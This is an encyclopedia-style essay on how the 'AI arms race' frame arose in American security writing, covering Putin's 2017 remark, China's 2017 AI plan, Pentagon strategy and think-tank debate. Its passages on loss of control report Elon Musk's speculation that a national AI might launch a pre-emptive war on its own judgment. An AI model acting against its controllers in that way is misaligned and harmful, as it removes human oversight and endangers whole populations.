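# The AI arms-race frame in US security writing after 2017

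## What the AI race frame is and who wrote in it

The AI arms-race frame describes the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race between states, chiefly the United States and China and, to a lesser degree, Russia. It became common in American security writing after 2017. In July of that year China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and in September Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Officials and analysts in Washington cited the two together as proof that a race had begun. Other analysts, some at the same think tanks, replied that "arms race" was the wrong term.

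Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defines framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient, meaning more noticeable or memorable to an audience. Willamette University's teaching page *Selection and Salience (Entman)* quotes his four functions of framing: defining a problem, diagnosing its cause, passing moral judgment and suggesting a remedy. A writer who describes AI as a race does all four. The problem is relative position, the cause is a rival's ambition, the moral judgment is that the rival's victory would be bad, and the remedy is to go faster. Entman added that frames can direct attention away from other aspects of an issue. For example, a faulty system that fails in every country that buys it has no obvious place in the race frame, which focuses on who is ahead.

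In 2020, Andrew Imbrie and colleagues at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied how the press used the language of an AI race. They counted any description of AI development as a race between two or more actors, whether governments or companies, including phrases such as "arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent". They also sorted each use by whether it was meant to motivate a change in policy, explain the state of the world, or criticise the frame itself. This sorting is useful because the phrase "AI arms race" alone shows very little about what the speaker wanted.

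### The race argument

Behind the frame stands an argument that its users often state only in part. In full it has three steps:

1. The country that leads in AI will gain decisive power over the others.
2. Rivals, above all China, are trying to be first.
3. The main danger is therefore falling behind, and the remedy is speed.

The conclusion needs one more assumption, which usually goes unspoken: that nothing about going fast is as dangerous as coming second.

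In *Don't Call It an 'Arms Race'* (Nextgov, 2019), Justin Sherman, a fellow at the think tank New America, disputed the claim about decisive power. Sherman pointed out that Chinese companies had invested billions of dollars in American AI firms, that American companies relied on Chinese manufacturing, and that researchers in the two countries wrote papers together. A better system for predicting cancer would help patients in both countries. Sherman still saw China as a rival, and wanted Washington to act more forcefully against Chinese theft of intellectual property.

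Critics who study Chinese policy dispute the claim about rivals' intentions. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published by the AI news site Transformer in 2026, argued that Beijing treats AI much like electricity, as something to spread through the economy, and has shown little sign of a state-led rush to build a single winning system. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, disputed the frame's conclusion, writing in *Killer Apps* (Foreign Affairs, 2019) that the real danger for each country was the perception of a race, which would push everyone to deploy unsafe systems.

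Many of the best-known objections concern only the label "arms race." In a special issue of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019), the Cambridge researcher Heather Roff called an arms-race orientation inaccurate and potentially dangerous, and the editors noted that most uses of AI are probably not military. CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) likened AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a nuclear device or a battleship. CNAS's commentary *The Algorithms of August* (2018) started from the same comparison but still predicted many arms races, involving many countries and some violent non-state groups. The objection to the label can be right without refuting the race argument, because a country could in principle gain decisive power through an economic contest in which weapons played a small part.

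### The institutions

Much of this writing came from a few think tanks and university centres close to government. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank in Washington, published the two 2018 pieces above, the longer of them in a series on AI and international security. It also hosted an important early speech on military AI by Robert Work, then the Pentagon's second-ranking official. Scharre worked there and later became its director of studies. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), also in Washington, hosted a conference on the Pentagon's technology strategy at which the defence secretary spoke (Carter, 2016, *Secretary of Defense Speech*). Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs issued a report on AI and national security in July 2017, the same month as China's plan. Sherman and the strategist Peter Singer were both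 at New America. Singer and Scharre are among the witnesses in a Senate hearing record on future threats (U.S. Senate, 2016), so Congress was hearing from these circles before the frame took hold.

In 2019 Georgetown University launched the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which it described as the largest American centre devoted to AI and policy. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Open Philanthropy (2019), a charitable funder, gave the centre $55 million over five years and filed the grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". A donor worried about the technology itself was thus funding a centre meant to advise policymakers on national security. Two CSET staff members, Helen Toner and Elsa Kania, tried to get past the race narrative in a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, *Beyond the Arms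 Race Narrative* (2019). Open Philanthropy, since renamed, is also the main backer of Transformer, one of the narrative's sharpest critics.

### What "AI" meant to these writers

In 2017, security analysts mostly thought of AI as software that does one job. Deputy Secretary Work had used cars to explain the idea to an audience in Brussels in April 2016. In *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*, he said cruise control is already narrow AI because the driver delegates to the car the authority to hold a speed. Lane warnings came next, then a button that lets the car park itself. Work also mentioned AlphaGo, the Google program that had just beaten a grand master at the board game Go in four games out of five, several years earlier than he had expected.

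On the military side Work (2015), in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, had named five "building blocks":

- learning systems that sift data for early signs of an attack, or respond when people would be too slow
- machines that help a person decide, such as the F-35 pilot's helmet, which gathers data from all around the aircraft into one display
- wearable electronics and similar aids for soldiers
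- crewed and uncrewed craft operating together
- semi-autonomous weapons built to keep working under jamming and cyber attack

Work's example of the first of these was Israel's Iron Dome, an air-defence system that calculates which incoming missiles will land on empty ground and does not intercept them.

Kania gave a similar inventory two years later in *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race*, published in Defense One. The Pentagon's Project Maven was using computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, to analyse video in the fight against the Islamic State. China's military was working on swarms and on decision aids for submarines. Much of the rest was logistics and predicting when equipment would need repair. Kania judged the technology so "nascent and brittle" that fully autonomous weapons were hardly imminent.

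This picture mostly left out two larger ideas. The first is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, along with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds them. The second is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' wishes in ways people can no longer stop or correct. Defence officials tended to raise such prospects in order to dismiss them. Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016) reports that Work assured an Atlantic Council audience in May 2016 that the Pentagon was not building Skynet or the Terminator, the murderous machines of the *Terminator* films. He offered Iron Man, a human in a powerful suit, as the better comparison. Scharre wrote in Foreign Affairs that there was no need to fear a robot uprising.

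Security writers did worry about "losing human control", but usually in another sense. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, used the words for a battlefield where machines act too fast for commanders to keep up, even if the machines work exactly as designed. The two meanings have since moved closer because writers now imagine a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). An essay in Time in 2023 warned that in an AI race "the winner may be advanced AI itself", and *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, starts from Washington and Beijing's pursuit of AGI.

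### Race language before 2017

AI researchers were using the phrase "AI arms race" as a warning two years before Putin's remark. On 28 July 2015, at a scientific conference in Buenos Aires, a group of them released the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. By the following day, more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and 11,000 other people had signed it, according to Tegmark's *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015). The letter described the "key question for humanity" as whether to start a global AI arms race or prevent one.

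The letter covered only weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, such as an armed quadcopter hunting for people who fit a description. It excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones because people choose their targets. The signatories expected autonomous weapons to be feasible within years. They argued that if one major power pressed ahead, others would follow, and that the weapons would become cheap and plentiful, "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", because they needed no rare or costly materials. Terrorists and warlords would then buy them on the black market. The signatories called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, citing the treaties on chemical and biological arms as precedents. In this reasoning, the first country to press ahead would set off the harm and gain no lasting benefit, so the prospect of a race is a reason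 to hold back.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon was arguing for haste, mostly using the word "competition". Its Third Offset strategy took its name from two earlier efforts to offset a rival's greater numbers with better technology. In the 1950s the United States relied on battlefield nuclear weapons to deter larger Soviet armies. When the Soviet Union caught up in nuclear arms, American planners turned in the 1970s to precision-guided conventional weapons. Work told the CNAS audience that by 2015 Russia and China were approaching parity in guided weapons too, and that the next edge would have to come from AI and autonomy.

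Work outlined the race argument in that speech, nineteen months before China's plan. He took a bank's advice to business, that early adopters of intelligent machines would gain an advantage and laggards would fall behind, and applied it to armed forces. He cited Chinese investment in robotics and a Russian general's forecast of fully robotic units as signs of what rivals intended. His conclusion, which came from the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, was that "We're already in this competition whether we like it or not" and that the country had better prepare to dominate it. The news site Inverse ran its account, *The Pentagon Is Worried About Killer Robots From China and Russia*, under a line about "racing China and Russia" for military AI domination.

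Yet Work held a much weaker version of the first step than later writers did. Because the technology came from commercial firms and would be available to everybody, he thought the United States "shouldn't count on a lasting advantage" and could only try to stay a little ahead of fast followers. Such a lead can win battles, but it falls well short of letting a country rule the world. Work's favourite parallel was the period between the world wars, when every major army could get radios and aircraft but only the Germans combined them into Blitzkrieg. By 1944, as Defense One quoted Work, the Allies were doing the same to the Germans.

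Work also saw that haste might lead states to hand lethal decisions to machines. *Work: Great-Power Competition Aims for Deterrence, Not War* (Pellerin, 2016) reports the Pentagon's stated rule that no machine would receive authority to make a lethal decision. Machines could act alone only in fields such as cyber and electronic warfare, where events move too fast for people to react. Work suspected that authoritarian governments would accept no such limit, because they distrust their own people and prefer full automation. The evidence for this was thin, chiefly the Soviet Union's plans for an automated strike system. But the suspicion led Work to ask the Atlantic Council on 2 May 2016 how the United States should respond if competitors "go to Terminators" while American machines only assist people, and the Terminators decide faster, "even if they're bad". Scharre, who quotes the question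 in full, calls this a classic security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure and prompt them to respond in kind. A government could therefore feel compelled to take people out of these decisions even if it sincerely wanted to keep them in charge.

Edward Geist used the phrase in a third way that year in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Geist treated the race as a fact, as the Pentagon treated its competition, and argued for managing the danger. In *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race*, Geist (2016) argued that the campaign for a ban on autonomous weapons had come too late, because AI research had been tied to defence from early on and the race was well under way. Geist added that a ban would miss some of the riskiest military uses of AI, which do not select targets themselves. Geist wanted AI researchers to develop a security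 culture, monitor new weapons technology and prepare for unofficial talks between experts from rival countries, known as Track II diplomacy, which might later lead to arms-control agreements.

As late as March 2017, the Future of Life Institute still used the phrase mainly as a warning. *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* (Conn, 2017) explained the principle that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons "should be avoided". Its evidence included a Pentagon request for $12 billion to $15 billion for "AI and autonomous weaponry". In the CNAS speech, Work had given the same range for war games, experiments and demonstrations to test whether the five building blocks were sound. Opponents of a race, like those who wanted to win it, could thus overstate the evidence for one.

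After 2017 officials took up the researchers' phrase and used it to support the Pentagon's older argument for speed. In 2018 Michael Griffin, the under secretary of defense, called for more American spending on AI, saying there might be an AI arms race "but we're not yet in it". Two years later Will Roper, the Air Force's chief buyer of equipment, warned of falling behind in a "digital arms race with China". Scharre, who collected both statements, noted that critics and proponents of military AI now both used the catchphrase. Some writers combined the two uses. In 2018 Lori Esposito Murray of the Council on Foreign Relations declared the United States "indisputably in an AI arms race" with China and Russia, in an article that warned against giving AI a role in decisions about nuclear weapons.

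## What Putin and China's plan said about leading in AI

American writers often quoted Putin's remark and China's 2017 plan together, as if both concerned the same prize. The remark was a few sentences in a broadcast for schoolchildren. The plan is a long government document on research, industry, public services and defence. Both are about leading in AI, but "leading" can mean at least three things:

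- rank in a field, when a country's laboratories or companies do better work than anyone else's, either across AI or in one part of it such as speech recognition
- being the main centre of innovation, when more of the new ideas, firms and skilled people gather in one country than in any other
- power over others, when a country's lead allows it to impose its will on them

The race argument depends on the leader in AI gaining power over other countries, but neither ranking first in AI nor being its main centre guarantees that power. A country could have the best speech recognition in the world and still be unable to dictate to its neighbours.

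### A lesson in Yaroslavl

Putin spoke in Yaroslavl, northeast of Moscow, on 1 September 2017, the Day of Knowledge, when the Russian school year starts. He was giving a televised "open lesson" called "Russia Focused on the Future", which accompanied a careers forum. RIA News' *President of Russia* (2017) announced that large employers, including the space agency Roscosmos and the nuclear company Rosatom, would help talented pupils at the forum choose a profession. RT, the Russian state-funded broadcaster, reported in *'Whoever leads in AI will rule the world'* (2017) that students and teachers from 16,000 schools took part and that the audience exceeded one million. A presidential election was six months away, and Sherwin (2017), in *Putin lectures Russian schoolchildren*, quoted Alexander Baunov of the Carnegie centre in Moscow, who had no doubt that the lesson was part of Putin's campaign.

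Putin's opening remarks in the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) are about competition in general. He told the pupils to do better than Russia's competitors all over the world, adding that he meant competitors, not enemies. He said that some countries had far more people than Russia and some had much more effective technology, so Russia needed "qualitatively new advances" to keep its sovereignty and give future generations better lives. He listed promising career fields, including space, energy, transport, biology and cognitive science, but did not mention AI anywhere in these remarks.

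The AI remark must therefore have come later in the event. Sherwin describes a half-hour lecture and notes that Putin also took questions. RT reported that the lesson lasted 45 minutes and that Putin spoke by satellite link to students across Russia about AI, medicine, space and the use of eye movements to operate machines. He most likely made the remark in this looser exchange. Neither RT nor the Associated Press, the American news agency whose report many outlets used, recorded what prompted it. An improvised answer to a pupil is weaker evidence of state policy than a line in a strategy document, and Nocetti (2020), in a study for the French institute Ifri, called the sentence hyperbole. But Putin made much the same claim two years later, so it was more than a slip.

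### The sentences around the quotation

RT's English version is the best known: "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." In the same passage, Putin said that AI brought "colossal opportunities, but also threats that are difficult to predict". He then warned that "it would be strongly undesirable if someone wins a monopolist position", in the translation used by the Associated Press in *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler'* (2017). He promised that if Russia became the leader, it would share its know-how with the entire world, as it shares its nuclear technology.

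*Russia's President Putin* (Venkatesan, 2017) reposted an account credited to the Russian state agency TASS, in which Putin said that Russia should start work at once if it did not want to be "the last in line". The Associated Press also reported his forecast that drones would fight future wars and that a side whose drones had lost would have to surrender.

In the quoted remarks, Putin did not say who the leader would be. AIwire's *Putin* (2017) noted on the day that "leader" could presumably refer to a company, a country or a region such as the European Union. Other reports specified a country when they paraphrased him. GantNews, an American news site, wrote that Putin said "the country" that took the lead would rule, although the sentence it then quoted began with "whoever". Translations of the monopoly sentence differ in the same way. In TASS's account, Putin warns against a monopoly by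 "any particular country", while in GantNews's he warns against one in any particular "pair of hands". It is natural to read a head of state who had just been talking about sovereignty as describing a contest between states, but reporters made this more explicit than he did.

Some outlets went further and reported a Russian plan to take over the world with AI. Three days later in Fortune, Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, corrected them by quoting Putin's sentences on monopoly and sharing. Meyer compared the warning to the fear of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the businessman Elon Musk that one project might reach superintelligence so quickly that it left every competitor behind. Nothing in Putin's reported words suggests that he had superintelligence in mind. His military example was drones, which fits the narrower idea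 of AI that American defence officials held at the time.

With the dropped sentences restored, Putin's remark is a warning about what a leader in AI could do, from the president of a country that had reason to expect someone else to lead. The full remark still includes the claim that the leader would rule, but Putin gave the pupils no reason to believe it. It therefore supports the first step of the race argument only as an assertion. It also offers very little evidence that Russia was trying to be first, since a government that hopes not to be last in line is trying to catch up.

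The promise to share deserves some scepticism. *Inside the Russian digital domain*, a brief from the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS), dismissed it, arguing that AI was worth too much to industry to give away. The comparison with nuclear technology is also less generous than it sounds, because states that export reactors choose their customers and set conditions. DIIS suggested that Putin may instead have been taking an early step towards an international agreement to limit military AI. Such limits would suit a state that expected to trail the United States and China. DIIS doubted that an agreement would work, because inspectors would need access to secret software that its owners could easily reprogram after the visit.

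Putin put the idea more carefully on 30 May 2019, at a meeting on AI in a Moscow school. According to TASS's *Putin notes importance of developing AI technology for quick decisions*, he said that if someone could have "a monopoly in the field of artificial intelligence", then "they will rule the world". This time he gave as his reason that AI can analyse huge amounts of information and reach decisions in real time. He also linked world rule to monopoly, where in 2017 he had linked it to leadership. A monopolist has no rivals with the technology, whereas a leader's rivals may catch up or be ahead in another part of the field. Defense One's *Putin Drops Hints about Upcoming National AI Strategy* (2019) blurred this difference by paraphrasing the claim as one about any government with "a big enough lead".

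Putin set a lower goal for Russia itself in that speech. He said the country needed "technological sovereignty" in AI for its economy and defence, and should become "one of the key platforms" where scientists from around the world work on hard problems. Leadership in this sense meant being one of several centres of innovation. At a later AI conference in Moscow, the Associated Press reported, he called the dominance of foreign AI in Russia "unacceptable, dangerous and inadmissible", partly because systems trained on Western data reflected Western ethics that he objected to. His most consistent worry over these years was that Russia would come to depend on other countries' AI.

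### The 2017 plan

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, completed the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July, six weeks before Putin's lesson. Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) published the whole text in English, as *Full Translation*, on 1 August through the think tank New America, whose DigiChina project translates and analyses Chinese technology policy.

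The State Council set goals in three steps, each with targets for the size of the AI industry and of the related industries it would drive.

| By | Overall aim | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep in step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
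| 2025 | Reach a world-leading level in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First set of laws, and the ability to assess and control AI security |
| 2030 | Reach world-leading levels in theory, technology and applications, and become the world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws and ethical norms |

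To meet these targets, the core industry would have to grow by a little over 20 per cent a year from 2020 to 2030. By 2030 the related industries would be ten times its size. Chinese planners thus expected much more of the economic gain to come from spreading AI through manufacturing, medicine, agriculture and cities than from the AI companies themselves.

Two of the senses of leadership appear in these goals. "World-leading levels" refers to rank, and several countries could reach such levels at once. Only one country can be "the world's primary AI innovation center," so readers who took the 2030 goal as an ambition to come first were right.

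They could also point to an openly competitive passage near the start of the plan. The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and said the major developed countries were adopting AI strategies to strengthen their economies and protect their security. It said China's position in national security and international competition had become more complex, so the country must "firmly seize the strategic initiative". Elsewhere it wrote of a "first-mover advantage" and of occupying the "commanding heights" of the technology. It wanted AI to strengthen national defence, and it called for civil-military integration, in which civilian and military institutions share research, platforms and results.

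After the passage on competition, the plan presents AI as a new engine of growth for an economy that needed reform. The next paragraph says AI would help with an ageing population, environmental limits, medical care, pensions and the courts. It also describes a harsher ambition for power over China's own people, in which AI would detect "group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and so help to maintain social stability.

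The State Council claimed that China ranked second in the world in scientific papers and patented inventions and led it in speech and image recognition. But it also acknowledged that China lacked major original results in areas including basic theory, core algorithms, key equipment and high-end chips, and that its supply of top AI talent was "far from meeting demand". Its remedies depended partly on other countries. It told officials to recruit leading scientists from abroad, and it told companies and laboratories to develop open-source tools and take part in AI research worldwide. It also gave companies rather than ministries the main role in choosing technical approaches and setting product standards. Several of these policies would conflict with an attempt to gain sole control of AI.

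The plan calls for the "safe, reliable, and controllable" development of AI. In the same passage, the State Council lists disrupted employment, violations of privacy, effects on law and social theories, and challenges to international relations and norms. It also mentions far-reaching effects on government, economic security, social stability and global governance. Most of these are problems of managing a society that uses AI, and the list does not include loss of control over the AI systems themselves. Even so, the State Council lists safeguards separately in its timetable, including laws and methods for testing the security of algorithms. The plan does not treat concern about risk as conflicting with the aim of leading in AI.

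### The translators' commentary

The translators published their own analysis, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), on the same day, in three separately signed parts. In his part, Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre argues that the plan was a product of ordinary central planning, "not a moonshot". He explains that Chinese leaders begin by naming the "dominant contradiction" of a period, the basic tension that holds the country back. From it they derive layers of smaller problems, which the government must solve before the country can move to the next stage. In 2017 the tension was between the nation's material needs and its lagging productivity, and since Deng Xiaoping's time the leadership had counted on science and technology to close the gap.

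Seen this way, the AI plan continued "informatization", the earlier drive to put government and business online. That drive had several aims that sometimes conflicted. Internet use grew fast and some Chinese companies became hugely successful, but neglect of security and compatibility caused problems that lasted for years. Creemers expected AI policy to suffer from the same mixture of aims. The American Moon programme had one clear goal, to send someone to the Moon and bring them back safely, while the AI plan, in his view, resembled a child's list for Santa, with many wishes and little on how to achieve them beyond spending money. He added that officials had included some phrases only to keep rival parts of the bureaucracy content.

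This is a good reason not to treat every grand phrase in the plan as a statement of intent. But Creemers did not dismiss the document, because drafting it had used real political capital and considerable resources would follow. He thought it would be a mistake to see it merely as "a Chinese ploy for world domination", since its drafters were mainly concerned with problems at home such as the cost of healthcare and crowded transport. Military modernisation was one goal among others. His argument still allows for rivalry as one of the plan's purposes, and the State Council's passage on competition shows that it was one.

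In the next part, Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group and Graham Webster of Yale Law School questioned what leading in AI would mean. Much AI depends on data from one language or place. A Chinese company might build the world's best language software for Chinese users but be unable to sell the same service in other languages. Self-driving cars need detailed maps that someone else may own. Any effort to lead in AI as a whole would have to cross borders. Triolo and Webster also doubted that the state would lead, because private companies had the data and could pay for the best people. They traced the plan to the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence and used AI to stay relevant. But they considered the plan's attention to regulation and ethics "uncommonly foresighted".

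Elsa Kania, the fourth translator, took the plan's competitive side more seriously. Kania wrote that Chinese leaders regarded AI innovation as a core part of international competition, that the plan's detailed agenda and funding made it more than rhetoric, and that China might even surpass the United States. China's armed forces intended to use AI to support command decisions, war-gaming and equipment, in preparation for what they called "intelligentized" warfare. Kania cautioned that it would not be easy to turn civilian breakthroughs into military ones. The translators thus disagreed about how much weight to give the plan's competitive passages, but none of them described a bid for sole control of AI.

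### From first place to power

Only Putin's remark connects leading in AI with ruling others. China's plan sets out an aim to lead and to be the main centre of AI innovation. Some of its language suggests a wish for power, such as "commanding heights" and the repeated references to national defence, but its goals for 2030 concern AI's benefits for China's economy, society and security, and include no claim to control other countries. People who make the race argument take their claim about decisive power from a Russian president and their best evidence of a rival's ambition from Chinese planners. The two fit together only if becoming the main centre of AI innovation would give China the kind of dominance that Putin feared.

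There are reasons to doubt that leading in AI would let a country rule the world. The United States has long been the main centre of the software industry, which has brought it wealth and influence but has not let it rule the world. China's planners also expected to keep using foreign talent and shared code, which make exclusive control harder. A defender of the race argument could answer that governments seldom publish their most aggressive aims, and that a country that became the main centre of a powerful technology might find uses for its position that nobody had planned in 2017. The first point is fair, but it means that evidence of hostile intent must come from outside the plan. The second depends on what AI can do for the country that leads in it, which no policy document could settle.

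Even careful readers could shift from one sense of leadership to another. In *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, a February follow-up essay for DigiChina, Triolo and Goodrich (2018) complained of "numerous unfounded reports" that China had already overtaken the United States. They wrote of China's push for "some kind of 'leadership'" and recalled that earlier Chinese campaigns for big data and the internet of things seemed to have petered out. Yet a table of Chinese policy documents in the same essay describes the 2017 plan as a roadmap for China "to dominate AI sector globally by 2030".

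## How two statements became a race narrative in Washington

Analysts in Washington were already arguing that AI would transform war before China published its plan or Putin spoke. In July 2017 Harvard's Belfer Center published *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a 132-page study by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan. According to Defense & Aerospace Report's *Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs* (2017), they wrote it on behalf of Jason Matheny, who then ran IARPA. That notice appeared on 18 July, two days before the State Council released its plan and six weeks before Putin's lesson.

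"Artificial Intelligence and National Security", a 2017 Belfer Center report, proposed that American policy should preserve technological leadership, support peaceful and commercial use, and mitigate catastrophic risk, but the race argument includes only the first of these goals.

Allen, who was also a fellow at CNAS, defended the study's premise to Wired the day after the notice. In *AI Could Revolutionize War as much as Nukes*, Simonite (2017) recalled that the great powers had banned the military use of aircraft in 1899, let the ban lapse five years later, and then used aircraft in the First World War. Allen said that "some technologies are so powerful as to be irresistible" and that armed forces around the world had come to the same conclusion about AI. His claim is close to the second step of the race argument, that rivals are trying to be first, but he inferred it from the technology's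 appeal to any military and did not single out any country.

### September 2017

On 4 September Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, shared an article about Putin's lesson and wrote on Twitter that "competition for AI superiority at national level" was in his opinion the most likely cause of a third world war. He named China and Russia and expected every country with strong computer science to join them. In July, according to Fortune (2017), he had called AI the greatest risk facing civilisation and asked for government intervention. He was therefore presenting the competition itself as a danger, as the signatories of the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons had done.

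In a second message, which The Moscow Times printed, Musk wrote that one of the AIs, rather than a country's leaders, might start the war if it judged a pre-emptive strike to be the "most probable path to victory". This is a crude picture of loss of control. Winning the competition would not protect a country from it, since the winner's own AI could be the one that strikes first.

The next day, Allen opened a CNN opinion article, *Putin and Musk are right: Whoever masters AI will run the world* (2017), with Putin's sentence about the ruler of the world and Musk's first message. Allen wrote that no head of state had put it so frankly before, but that national security leaders in the United States, China and elsewhere increasingly shared Putin's view. He cited the Belfer study's finding that AI would probably bring a revolution in military technology comparable to aircraft and nuclear weapons.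 He took this to mean that Musk was correct that each country was pursuing AI superiority and that the pursuit brought new risks.

Those three words hide a gap in the reasoning, because an estimate of what a technology could do for armies is not evidence of what a particular government is doing about it. The headline also goes further than the study, since neither aircraft nor nuclear weapons made any country the ruler of the world. Allen did keep Musk's point that the competition itself was dangerous, but a reader who saw only the headline would have seen just Putin's claim and two famous people supporting it.

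Within days of Putin's remark, Wired ran *AI Fuels New Global Arms Race*, which opened with Putin offering Russian students "tips on planetary domination". CSET's notes date the article to 8 August 2017, after China's plan but before Putin's remark. That date cannot be right, because Wired wrote in the first sentence that the Russian school year began "last Friday", and Putin gave his lesson on Friday 1 September. The headline was therefore part of the reaction to Putin's remark, and CSET probably has the month wrong.

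In *Russia, AI, and the future of war*, Levine (2017) wrote for Axios that Putin's more reassuring remarks, about the undesirability of a monopoly and Russia's willingness to share, had been "lost in the din" because of his recent record of shaking the foundations of the West. Levine credited this explanation to the Belfer study, but the study was older than the speech, so it more likely came from Allen, whom the article also quotes. Putin's record reasonably explains why readers distrusted his promise to share, but it is a weaker reason for believing his sentence about ruling the world, which he said the same morning.

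On 26 September CNAS released the podcast episode *National Competition in Artificial Intelligence* (2017). In a short notice for the episode, CNAS put Putin's claim about power next to Musk's warning about war and asked, "Are we at risk of an AI arms race?" At this point CNAS was still treating the race as a possibility.

### Putin beside the 2030 goal

Writers soon replaced Musk's statement with China's plan in the usual opening. That November, *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania 2017), a CNAS report on China's military use of AI, mentioned the Obama administration's 2016 research strategy, then listed China's plan and Putin's remark one after the other. Putin's remark, which when paired with Musk's had suggested that competition might end in catastrophe, now suggested that the prize was enormous and that a capable rival had set a date for winning it.

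The boldest early version of the race narrative was a sponsored article in The Atlantic, produced by the consultancy and defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS. Transformer counts it among the first reactions to China's plan and quotes its claim that the United States stood "at the precipice of another defining moment in history", in a contest at least as consequential as the space race. The comparison suited Booz Allen, which sells technology services to the government, because the space race had a clear finishing line and a very large public budget.

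Academic and policy writers used the same material more cautiously. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, began *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) with Putin, whom he credited with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics. He kept Putin's sentence about threats that are difficult to predict, which many other writers cut. CNAS's general report on AI (June 2018) put China's national plan and Putin's remark in adjacent sentences. Its next paragraph covered work, the balance between labour and capital, and an estimate that existing technology could automate roughly 45 per cent of the tasks in American jobs. CNAS used the two statements as evidence that governments took AI seriously, and they do support that point.

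Military publications drew a stronger conclusion. *The Future of Destruction*, an article from the US Defense Department information centre HDIAC, argued that the United States had to seek technological superiority to counter advances by Russia and China. As evidence, it quoted a line from China's 2017 plan saying that "the world's major developed countries" treat AI as a major strategy for competitiveness and national security. China's State Council had cited those countries' strategies to justify its own, and the article then cited the Chinese plan to justify an American effort. Each side could cite the other's documents in good faith, and the case for a race would grow stronger each time, even if neither government had set out to dominate.

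By 2019 the wording of both statements had changed. In *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield*, an article in the National Defense University's journal PRISM, Davis (2019) attributed to Putin the view that "the nation that rules in AI" would rule the world, where most translations have "whoever becomes the leader". President Xi Jinping, Davis wrote, was less outspoken but had committed China to become "the dominant AI power by 2030", where the plan's phrase was "the world's primary AI innovation center". Davis added the line "Whoever rules the waves rules the world", which he credited to the naval strategist Alfred Thayer Mahan, and reported mounting fears of a "Sputnik moment", a shock like the Soviet satellite launch of 1957.

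The rest of the article is much calmer than its first paragraph. Davis, a researcher at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, asked what would follow "if there is an AI arms race". He blamed much of the "near-hysteria" on a fuzzy view of the technologies that the term AI covers, and judged that in business and science AI was mostly an improvement on existing data analysis. He worried that better sensors and targeting could expose missiles and submarines to a first strike and so weaken nuclear deterrence, which would matter even if neither country were ahead. His argument did not depend on the two quotations that opened the article.

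By January 2019, American intelligence officials no longer described an AI race as hypothetical. In that month's annual threat assessment, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's spy agencies, referred to "the global race to develop artificial intelligence". Officials expected the race to speed up the development of "application-specific" systems, so they still had narrow tools in mind.

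### Whether 2017 fixed the narrative

These texts show that some influential people used the two statements together, but not how common race language was or whether it spread because of the events of 2017. Answering those questions requires counts, and the best known come from CSET.

For *Mainframes*, its August 2020 study of race language, CSET searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published between 2012 and 2019 by the news agency Reuters, the defence news site Defense One and the journal Foreign Affairs. The researchers defined the competition frame to include military phrases, historical comparisons such as "Cold War", contests over territory ("supremacy in Europe") or resources, and any other rivalry. They sorted each use by whether it served to motivate a change in policy, explain or critique.

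The number of articles containing the frame grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, two years before the statements that supposedly started the race. Explanation was the most common purpose throughout, though motivation and critique became more common. Both appeared more often in Defense One, which mixes news with opinion, than in Reuters. In the United States, the people who most often used the frame for motivation came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Defense Department. Abroad, they came from the French and Russian governments. China's government is not on that list, perhaps because of its own choice of words or because all three outlets publish in English.

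The number of articles about an AI race can rise while their share of AI coverage falls. If articles about AI triple while articles about an AI race double, the share about a race drops by a third. CSET read the decline in share as a sign that reporting had become more sophisticated and diverse. It could equally reflect a large increase in routine stories about new products and company earnings, which would lower the share without changing the mind of anyone in government.

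The 2015 peak counts against the simple account that Putin and the State Council introduced a new way of talking about AI and the press took it up. The peak is consistent with other events that year, when AI researchers published their warning about an arms race in autonomous weapons and Robert Work told CNAS that the United States was already in a competition. But the frame also covers rivalry between companies, so the peak isn't evidence about China in particular.

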